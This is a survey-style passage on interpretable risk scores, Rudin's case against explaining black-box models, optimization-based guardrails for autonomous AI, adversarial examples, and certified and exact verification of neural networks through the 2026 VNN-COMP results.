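Doctors and courts also use risk scores, which they calculate by adding a few small whole numbers. In CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk, a patient gets two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older. A panel of experts chose those points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presents RiskSLIM, a method that chooses the points by optimization instead. It looks for whole numbers that make the predicted probabilities fit the data as well as possible, with a penalty for each feature that receives points.

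*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a score of this kind for predicting arrest within three years of release from prison. Its five items include one point for being aged 18 to 24 at release, one point for having two or more prior arrests, and minus one point for being aged 40 or over. A total of *s* points means a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^(1−*s*)). One point gives a probability of 50%, and a person released at 22 with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, which gives 73.1%.

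The usual shortcut is to fit a model with fractional coefficients and round them, which can go wrong as it did in the earlier example of the three projects. RiskSLIM's measure of fit is a convex function, so every tangent to it lies below it. The program replaces the function with a set of tangents, which makes the problem much easier to solve and gives a lower bound on the best achievable score. Adding tangents tightens the bound. Earlier algorithms of this type had to solve this easier problem completely before adding each tangent, and on whole-number problems each round took far longer than the last. Ustun and Rudin instead run one branch-and-bound search and add tangents as it finds whole-number solutions.

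They report that training a score takes minutes and that the time grows only in proportion to the number of cases. They used the method with Massachusetts General Hospital to predict seizures in intensive care. It also produced a screening questionnaire for adult ADHD, after one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by hand. The certificate is useful even when the result is poor, because if the best possible score with five items is too inaccurate, the hospital knows that the five-item limit is the cause and that a longer search won't help.

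Ustun and Rudin suggest that the same approach could impose fairness and safety requirements, and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on safety. However, problem size is a limitation. According to Justin and colleagues, exact methods for risk scores handle dozens of features. An extension that works directly on continuous measurements, without first converting them into yes-or-no features, has found solutions proved optimal only with five features or fewer.

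### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's essay mainly argues against a popular alternative, training a model that nobody can read and then explaining it. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that the simpler model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, a judge can't tell whether a particular defendant is among the other 10%.

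An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a tool using only those two factors could produce the same pattern. For images, a common kind of explanation highlights the regions that matter to a network's answer. Rudin shows a picture of a dog in which almost the same regions are highlighted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and as evidence for "flute".

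As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The CORELS algorithm found this list and proved it optimal in under a minute. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long form is also more likely to contain a typing error. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.

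Rudin proposed banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

COMPAS is an awkward example for this argument because, by Rudin's account, experts designed it without standard machine learning, and it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts don't need a secret formula, but not that a short list of rules can replace a complicated learned model. The credit-scoring company FICO's 2018 competition is better evidence. The organizers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well on these data as black boxes with explanations.

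The 90% argument is strongest when someone has to justify a decision about one person. It is weaker for an engineer looking for faults, since an imperfect explanation can still suggest places for the engineer to check. One of Rudin's own examples suggests this. A network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from a certain type of machine. Rudin writes that even an explanation of the black box would have revealed this.

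### How much accuracy simple models lose

Rudin argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to errors in the data.

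An example from Justin and colleagues suggests why people may overestimate how much accuracy a simple model loses. They fitted crime data from 1,993 cities by ordinary regression on 100 features, which explained 84% of the variation. When they allowed only four features, the lasso, a popular shortcut, explained 25%, while an exact search for the best four explained 81%. Most of the drop from 84% to 25% therefore came from the shortcut rather than the four-feature limit, but someone who had tried only the lasso would have concluded that a simple model can't fit these data.

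The lasso penalizes the total size of the coefficients instead of counting how many are nonzero. Relaxing the exact problem in the obvious way gives the same penalty. Let *z* be 1 if the model uses a feature and 0 if not, and require the feature's coefficient *θ* to lie between −*Mz* and *Mz* for some large number *M*. If *z* may be a fraction, its smallest allowed value is |*θ*|/*M*, so the penalty for using a feature becomes a penalty on the size of its coefficient. Because this relaxation is so weak, solvers could handle only dozens or low hundreds of features. A tighter one raised the limit to the low thousands, and in 2022 Hussein Hazimeh and colleagues reported that a purpose-built search had found optimal solutions to problems with hundreds of thousands of features or more. For sparse logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, the limit is still in the hundreds.

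Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate simple models. When data are limited, many different models fit them about equally well, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, though the argument doesn't prove that one exists for any given dataset. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) applies this idea by approximating the whole set of near-optimal trees, giving up exact optimality for speed. The argument also suggests that simple models do best where there is little to predict. The optimal tree for the COMPAS records is wrong about a third of the time, and COMPAS itself does no better than a short list of rules, so a complicated model may not improve predictions on such data.

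Rudin grants that deep learning has large advantages for images, where a model using only a few pixels would make no sense. Rudin's group instead built networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. However, they are still deep networks, and nobody has a certificate that they are the best of their kind. Justin and colleagues are more cautious than Rudin about accuracy in general. They accept that interpretable models may be less accurate, by an amount that depends on the field, and prefer them in high-stakes work if the loss is small.

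Interpretable models are even harder to build for language. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so a decision tree has no short list of yes-or-no features to test, and a model that writes text has to choose each word from tens of thousands. Rudin's essay doesn't discuss language models. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) narrowed the problem by arguing that machine learning had developed for low-stakes uses such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where black boxes do less harm. The distinction between low and high stakes is less helpful once companies let language models place orders or schedule patients.

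### From solver to system architect

Professional societies had meanwhile started to bring the two fields together. In 2021 INFORMS, the main American society for operations research, and SIGAI, a society of AI researchers, joined the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research, to organize three workshops. The first was online in September 2021. The second, in Atlanta in August 2022, was about trustworthy AI, and the consortium's *AI-OR-II-Workshop-Report-Out* attributes some of the difficulty of working together to "cultural differences" between the fields. For the third, the organizers asked in 2023 for problems that neither field could solve alone, and the final report appeared in April 2025. *Synergizing Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research*, by Fellows of INFORMS, cites an earlier appeal for collaboration, a 1987 article called "Two heads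 are better than one".

In a tutorial also from 2025, Justin and colleagues apply mixed-integer optimization to fairness, to choosing treatments and to data that change after training, as well as to readable models. They also use it to explain black-box models, by finding the smallest change to an application that would reverse a decision. Rudin had criticized such explanations, partly because the smallest change may not be the easiest one for the applicant to make.

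In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) propose a larger role for operations research as AI systems become more autonomous. Their premise, which they call the autonomy paradox, is that a system needs more structure around it when it has more freedom to act. When people make the decisions, operations research serves as a solver that recommends plans. When an AI system proposes actions under human supervision, it becomes a guardrail that checks each proposal against fixed limits. When the system acts alone, operations research becomes the architect that sets the objectives, the permitted actions and the conditions for handing control back.

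Their main example is a factory that supplies a distribution centre. If the factory has *I* units in stock and makes *x* more, it can ship at most *I* + *x*. With 40 in stock and 10 newly made, it cannot ship 60, so a checking program can reject a proposal to do so or reduce it to 50, no matter how the AI system arrived at it. Dai and colleagues also want the ordering policy to minimize the expected cost under the worst pattern of demand, delays and breakdowns within a stated range, while keeping the probability of running out below a set level. If deliveries slow down or orders start to vary widely, a simple stocking rule takes over, and if the trouble persists, a person must approve each commitment.

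Dai and colleagues call their article "conceptual and design-oriented". They set up the factory problem but don't solve a case of it, and they don't prove anything about a language model. In their discussion of hospitals, they say that assurance belongs outside the language model, in monitoring and decision rules. A guarantee of this kind can show that no shipment exceeds the recorded stock, but not that the shipment is sensible.

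They also recommend models that generate demand scenarios by a deterministic process from a random starting point, so that an auditor can replay any run exactly. They acknowledge that this doesn't make a system safe and can spread an error faster if the limits are wrong. To check neural networks directly, they suggest searching for an input that makes the network break a constraint, and they consider mixed-integer optimization a natural tool for this.

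## Adversarial examples and the first certified defences, 2017–2019

Researchers have searched for inputs that make neural networks break a constraint since 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The matching specification is simple. Given a picture *x* that people have already labelled and a small number *ε*, every picture whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most *ε* should get the same label as *x*. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, then *ε* = 0.1 lets an attacker change each pixel by up to a tenth of the full range.

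Seshia and colleagues had raised the difficulty of defining in pixels what a person looks like. The specification avoids this difficulty because it requires only that the classifier's answer stay the same near a picture whose answer is known. This is much less than anyone wants from a classifier, but it gave researchers a property of a learned component that they could try to prove. They worked mostly with two collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

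### Defences that passed their own tests

At first most defenders relied on experiments. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes the result as an arms race. A training method called distillation stopped adversarial examples until two researchers designed an attack that got past it. One group argued that adversarial examples were not a concern in realistic settings, where an object's angle and distance vary, and another group then made examples that still worked when these varied.

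*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the best-known count of failures. It examines nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each argued, without a proof, that its defence withstood an attacker who knows everything about the network. The three researchers defeated six of the defences completely and a seventh partially, while staying within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

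Attackers usually search for adversarial examples by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the network's error. All seven defences made the gradient useless, some without their designers intending it. This defeated the usual search but did not remove the adversarial examples, which other search methods could still find. One team had dismissed a stronger attack on its defence as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues reduced that defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another team had combined a new way of encoding pixels with an older training method and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The true figure was at most 30%, whereas the older method alone gave about 50%, so the new encoding had made the network easier to fool.

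Most of these teams had tested their defences against attacks that were standard at the time. But as Athalye and colleagues put it, a defender must show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. The sampling bound doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs the way the tester did.

In response, Athalye and colleagues asked researchers to state exactly what the attacker may know and change, and to attack their own defences with methods designed for them. They also listed warning signs. For example, an attack that may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so if it sometimes fails in a test, the attack is flawed and its results mean little. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel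 and colleagues (2022) confirmed that it misses some cases in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

### Training against the worst case

Two of the nine defences held up, and both trained the network on adversarial examples. The more successful came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for network weights *θ* that make the average loss small, where the loss *L* measures how wrong the network is about a picture *x* with label *y*. Mądry and colleagues instead set out to solve

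min over *θ* of the average, over pictures (*x*, *y*), of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ],

where *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner problem is to find the most damaging change to each picture, which is the attacker's task. The outer problem is to find the weights that do best against those changes. Problems of this form are the subject of robust optimization, and Mądry and colleagues trace them back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied decisions that minimize the maximum risk in the 1930s and 1940s. Dai and colleagues' ordering policy has the same structure.

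An exact solution to the inner problem would give the largest loss that any permitted change could cause, so if that loss were small, the network would have a guarantee. But the loss has many separate peaks as the picture varies, and no practical method is sure to find the highest. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the permitted set and climbed towards a peak in small steps. They repeated this from 100,000 starting points for each of several pictures and found that the peaks were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find a much higher peak, so a network trained against their attack would resist all other gradient-based attacks.

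On MNIST with *ε* = 0.3, their network labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8%. The network also had to be large, because small ones trained this way put every picture in the same class.

These figures are evidence of robustness but don't prove it, because accuracy against any particular attack is only an upper limit on accuracy against the strongest possible one. On MNIST, accuracy was 95.6% against a one-step attack, 93.2% against a 40-step attack, and 89.3% against a 100-step attack repeated from 20 starting points. A stronger attack might lower it further. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not rule out isolated peaks where the loss was much higher. They compared their assumption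 about attackers to the assumption in cryptography that an attacker has limited computing time, but they had no equivalent of Rabin's proof that breaking his scheme is as hard as factoring large numbers.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) argued in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that approximate solutions also cause trouble during training. Training against an attack minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding errors, and the training procedure can't distinguish between the two. Mądry and colleagues had seen the second outcome. Networks they trained against a one-step attack with a large *ε* learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to the multi-step one.

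Their own method has a much better record. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level, and measured 47% on CIFAR-10. But they noted that it was hard to apply to large photographs, and that training against one kind of change gave only limited protection against others. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey for optimization researchers, covered the min-max formulation and warned that merely adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

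### Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance network exactly

The alternative was to solve the inner problem exactly, at least for small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system that Platzer had analysed. The system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had experimentally replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network took in the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scored five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

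Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended in failure, the sampling bound would show only that the failure rate was below about two in a million for encounters like those simulated. Katz and colleagues wanted to cover every combination of inputs in a given range.

Each network consisted of 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard tool of operations research, can be used to answer questions about it. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits.

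Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of "on" and "off" units. It starts with values that may be inconsistent, such as a unit with input −1 and output 2, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. It also narrows the range of each unit's input as it works, and a unit whose input can't be negative needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that they often had to split on only about a tenth of the units, because the ranges then determined whether the rest were on or off.

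They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle for which nobody knows a method that is always fast, so no verification method is likely to be fast on every network. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three statements is true", can all hold at once. A network can check such a condition because, when *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are each 0 or 1, 1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃) is 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding up these units counts how many conditions hold, so asking whether any input makes the count complete amounts to solving the puzzle. Like Meyer's lower bound, this result concerns only the worst case.

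Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. For 42 networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The networks score each possible piece of advice, and the lowest score determines which is given. For 41 networks, they proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They ran out of time on four others, after about 110 hours of computing in all. They also found an input for which one network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers were going to retrain the network.

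Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks. The researchers then judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks were built to favour their previous advice. The fault was in the specification, as De Millo and colleagues might have predicted. The search exposed it by producing counterexamples that people could judge, whereas a successful proof of a badly chosen property gives no sign that anything is wrong.

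Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not make the proofs fully sound. The proofs also covered only the networks' advice, and did not show that aircraft following it would stay apart. To show that, Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with Platzer and others' analysis of the lookup table. The ACAS Xu networks became the usual example for arguing that verification could work on real systems, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites them for this purpose.

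### A ReLU as a yes-or-no variable

Katz and colleagues had also tried Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer problems. It solved three of eight simple test questions within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight. Gurobi's poor result had much to do with how the problem was formulated. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) later made the solver-based approach 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex's published times on a related task.

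Suppose a unit's input *x* lies between *l* and *u*, where *l* is negative and *u* positive. The following constraints, with *a* either 0 or 1, hold exactly when *y* = ReLU(*x*):

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x*, *y* ≤ *ua*, *y* ≤ *x* − *l*(1 − *a*).

If *a* = 0, the first and third constraints force *y* to be 0, and the second then requires *x* to be 0 or less. The fourth becomes *y* ≤ *x* − *l*, which always holds because *y* is 0 and *x* is at least *l*. If *a* = 1, the second and fourth constraints force *y* to equal *x*, and the first requires *x* to be 0 or more. The variable *a* thus represents whether the unit is on. In *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques*, a lecture to operations researchers, Kronqvist (2024) credited this encoding to two earlier papers, one by Alessio Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti and the other by Matteo Fischetti and Jason Jo.

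A network with two units shows what the encoding gains. Let

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5), with *x* between 0 and 1.

The fastest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so the difference lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct, but the output never reaches either of them. To reach −0.5, for example, the first unit would have to be at 0 while the second is at 0.5, and no single value of *x* produces both.

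Splitting into cases removes the error. The first unit is always on because *x* is never negative, so it needs no yes-or-no variable. If the second unit is off, *x* is at most 0.5 and the output is *x*, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If the second unit is on, the output is *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range is therefore 0 to 0.5. If the specification requires that the output never exceed 0.6, splitting can prove that the network meets it, but interval arithmetic cannot.

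To check a classifier, the solver searches for a permitted picture for which the classifier scores a wrong label above the right one. Any such picture is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists shows that the classifier is robust at the original picture. Tjeng and colleagues call this method complete because, given enough time, it always either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

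Most of their speed came from the limits *l* and *u*. They computed rough limits by interval arithmetic, then tightened them only for units that could still be either on or off. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units, an average of 121 remained uncertain per picture, and each picture took about 3.5 seconds. When they replaced *l* and *u* with a single number large enough to serve for both, as several earlier researchers had done, the average time rose to more than an hour.

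The largest network they checked had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the pictures. The computation was impressive, but the network mislabelled 73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures. Kronqvist judged in 2024 that the encoding works well for a few hundred units. His figure is easier to reconcile with the 107,496 if one counts only the units in doubt. Another network, also with 4,804 units but trained by Mądry's method, had 546 in doubt and took 136 seconds per picture.

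### Convex bounds that can guide training

Exact methods were too slow to use during training because they would have to solve the inner problem again at every step. Wong and Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford independently avoided this by computing an upper bound on the worst-case loss and training the network to make that bound small. A loose bound overstates the worst-case loss, so training tends to move away from parameters where the bound is loose.

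Wong and Kolter started from the relaxation in which *a* may be any fraction between 0 and 1. The constraints then reduce to

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x*, *y* ≤ *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*),

which describe a triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU. In the example, the second unit's input is *x* − 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output is at most *x*/2. The network's output is then at least *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2, and at most the smaller of *x* and 0.5. Over all *x*, this gives 0 to 0.5, the exact range, without any splitting.

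The relaxation is not always this tight. Shifting the same function to the right gives ReLU(*x* − 0.25) − ReLU(*x* − 0.75), whose true range is still 0 to 0.5. Now each unit could be active or inactive, and the triangles allow the first to output as much as 0.75*x* and the second as much as 0.25*x*. At *x* = 0.75 the first could be at 0.5625 while the second is at 0, and at *x* = 0.25 the first could be at 0 while the second is at 0.0625. The bound is therefore −0.0625 to 0.5625. This is better than interval arithmetic, which gives −0.25 to 0.75, but it can't confirm that the output stays below 0.55. Kronqvist notes that such errors grow with each added unit and layer.

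Finding the worst case within the triangles is a linear program, an optimization problem without whole-number variables. Solving one for every picture and every wrong label would still be too slow. But every linear program has a dual, a second linear program, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid bound on the original, even if that solution isn't optimal. The multiplier 2.5 in the example of the three projects worked the same way. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of their problem has almost the same form as the backward pass that training already uses to compute gradients. Once the limits *l* and *u* are known, one slightly modified backward pass therefore yields a bound.

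On MNIST with *ε* = 0.1, their network mislabelled 1.80% of unaltered digits, and they proved that no permitted attack could raise its error above 5.82%. An ordinary network of the same design, for which the method could prove no bound below 100%, mislabelled 1.07% of unaltered digits and 81.68% under attack. On pictures of clothing, which were harder, training for robustness raised the error on unaltered pictures from 9.36% to 21.73%, and they proved a limit of 34.53% under attack.

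Raghunathan and colleagues used a different relaxation, which is easiest to explain with a linear classifier. Suppose the score for the right label is a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights 3, −2 and 1. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6, so a score of 0.8 stays positive and the label is safe. In a neural network the effective weights vary, because units turn on and off as the picture changes. Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the largest total weight that any on-off pattern could produce, including patterns that no picture would cause.

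Finding the exact value of that maximum resembles solving MAXCUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. MAXCUT is as hard as 3-SAT, but in 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson had found a good relaxation of it. Their relaxation replaces each product of two variables with an entry in a matrix and constrains the matrix as a whole, which computers can do efficiently. The resulting bound depends only on the neural network's weights, so it needs computing only once per network, not for each picture.

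This method applied only to networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST with *ε* = 0.1, it produced a network with 4.2% error on unaltered digits and a proven upper limit of 35% error under attack. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) then extended the approach to ReLU networks of any depth. The new relaxation was tight enough to give meaningful guarantees for three networks trained with other methods.

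Wong and Kolter had thought exact solvers too difficult to scale even to medium-sized networks like theirs. Tjeng and colleagues applied an exact solver to Wong and Kolter's smaller MNIST design, which let them measure how far the estimates from both attacks and bounds were from the exact values. Each row below describes a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method for that value of *ε*.

| *ε* | Error on unaltered digits | Error under a strong attack | Exact worst-case error | Limit proved by the convex bound |
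|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At *ε* = 0.1 the attack missed adversarial examples for 0.27% of the digits, while the convex bound failed to certify 1.44% that were safe. At *ε* = 0.4 these figures rose to almost 10% and more than 13%. The attack was more accurate than the bound in every row, but its errors always made the network look safer than it was. The exact method did not always find the true figure. For the network with the 35% limit, Tjeng and colleagues could only place it between 14.36% and 30.81% before time ran out.

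The amount of computation required was the main obstacle to going further. Training the MNIST network took Wong and Kolter five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Computing the limits *l* and *u* required work for every pixel, which made the method infeasible for photographs of normal size. Wong and Kolter also pointed out that limits on pixel changes leave out many real attacks. Other researchers had fooled face-recognition software with specially made glasses, and image classifiers with simple rotations.

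### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing made certificates possible for much larger networks by treating the network as a black box. Given a picture, the method adds random noise to every pixel, asks the network for a label, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the picture smaller than

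*r* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

can alter the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof depends on how much two overlapping clouds of noise can differ. Moving the picture by a distance *d* moves the centre of its cloud by *d*/*σ* standard deviations. For any network, this lowers Φ⁻¹(*p*A) by at most *d*/*σ* and raises Φ⁻¹(*p*B) by at most the same amount. The worst case is a network whose labels change along flat boundaries at right angles to the move. In the example, a move of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which could lower *p*A to 0.5 and raise *p*B to 0.5, so the first label stays ahead for any shorter move.

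Earlier versions of randomized smoothing derived weaker certificates from differential privacy, a technique for limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) and its successors analyse the worst case directly, and this approach has performed best, according to Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) in *Position*.

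Several of the defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated had also relied on randomness, which confused the attacker's search. The smoothing proof holds however the attacker searches, even if the attacker knows the network completely.

The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it isn't comparable with the *ε* of the earlier results. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a distance of 2.8. A radius of 0.64 allows a change of only about 0.023 to every pixel, although an attacker who alters only a few pixels can change each of them much more.

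Nobody can compute *p*A and *p*B exactly for a large network, so the method estimates conservative bounds on them from random samples. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, as does the result of Rabin's test for primes, which also relies on random sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, *p*A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and with *σ* = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.23. If all of 10,000 copies agree, the radius rises only to 1.60. A larger *σ* increases the radius if *p*A stays the same, but the network then has to recognise noisier images, which usually lowers *p*A.

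Smoothing works with almost any network and any training method, whereas interval and convex bounds usually require special training and suit only certain designs. Each answer requires many runs of the network, though computers can process the noisy copies in parallel. The certificate applies to the majority vote over those copies, not to the network itself. Like the other certificates, it shows only that the label will not change, and Cullen and colleagues object that a wrong label can also be certified.

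## Neural network verification since 2020: scale and criticism

The first research teams to verify neural networks each chose their own networks and computers, which made their results hard to compare. In 2020 researchers founded the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) to compare tools under equal conditions, and have held it every year since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked thirteen.

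### Scoring and results in 2026

Each question in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for correctly reporting that the specification holds or for finding an input that violates it. It gets nothing if it runs out of time and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The questions are grouped into sets called benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get scores in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 questions counts as much as one with 1,080.

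The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions. These are the results of the top five tools and of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered for comparison.

| Place | Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Specifications reported to hold | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
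| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, also won in 2025. It solved 93.8% of the questions. Almost a third of them come from a single benchmark of very small networks, safeNLP, on which it solved everything. Without safeNLP its share is 90.9%. Neither figure estimates how many networks in general use anyone could verify, because the people who propose benchmarks choose questions that suit the competition. For several benchmarks they removed questions that a simple method could already answer.

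SuperSimple runs a standard attack, then tries to prove the specification using bounds without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the progress the competition rewards is therefore in proving that no counterexample exists.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck came close to the winner and received no penalties. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP questions but received 86 penalties, which reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

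### How α,β-CROWN combines bounds with branching

α,β-CROWN bounds each unit of a network between two straight lines. For a ReLU that could be on or off, the upper line is the sloping edge of the triangle that Wong and Kolter used. The lower line is *αx*, where *x* is the unit's input and *α* may be any number from 0 to 1. Every such choice is valid because a ReLU's output is never below *αx*. The tool combines the lines layer by layer into a bound on the network's output, then adjusts the values of *α* by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as it can.

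Take the earlier example

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* − 0.25) − ReLU(*x* − 0.75), with *x* between 0 and 1,

and suppose the specification requires the output to stay below 0.55. The upper line for the first unit is 0.75*x*, and the lower line for the second is *α*(*x* − 0.75). The output is therefore at most 0.75*x* − *α*(*x* − 0.75). If *α* is 0 or 1, this expression can reach 0.75. The best choice is *α* = 0.75, which gives 0.5625 for every *x*. That is still too high, although the true maximum is 0.5.

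The tool now branches on the first unit. If the unit is off, *x* is at most 0.25, so the second unit is off too and the output is 0. If the first unit is on, its output is exactly *x* − 0.25. With *α* = 1 for the second unit, the network's output is then at most (*x* − 0.25) − (*x* − 0.75) = 0.5, so both cases meet the specification.

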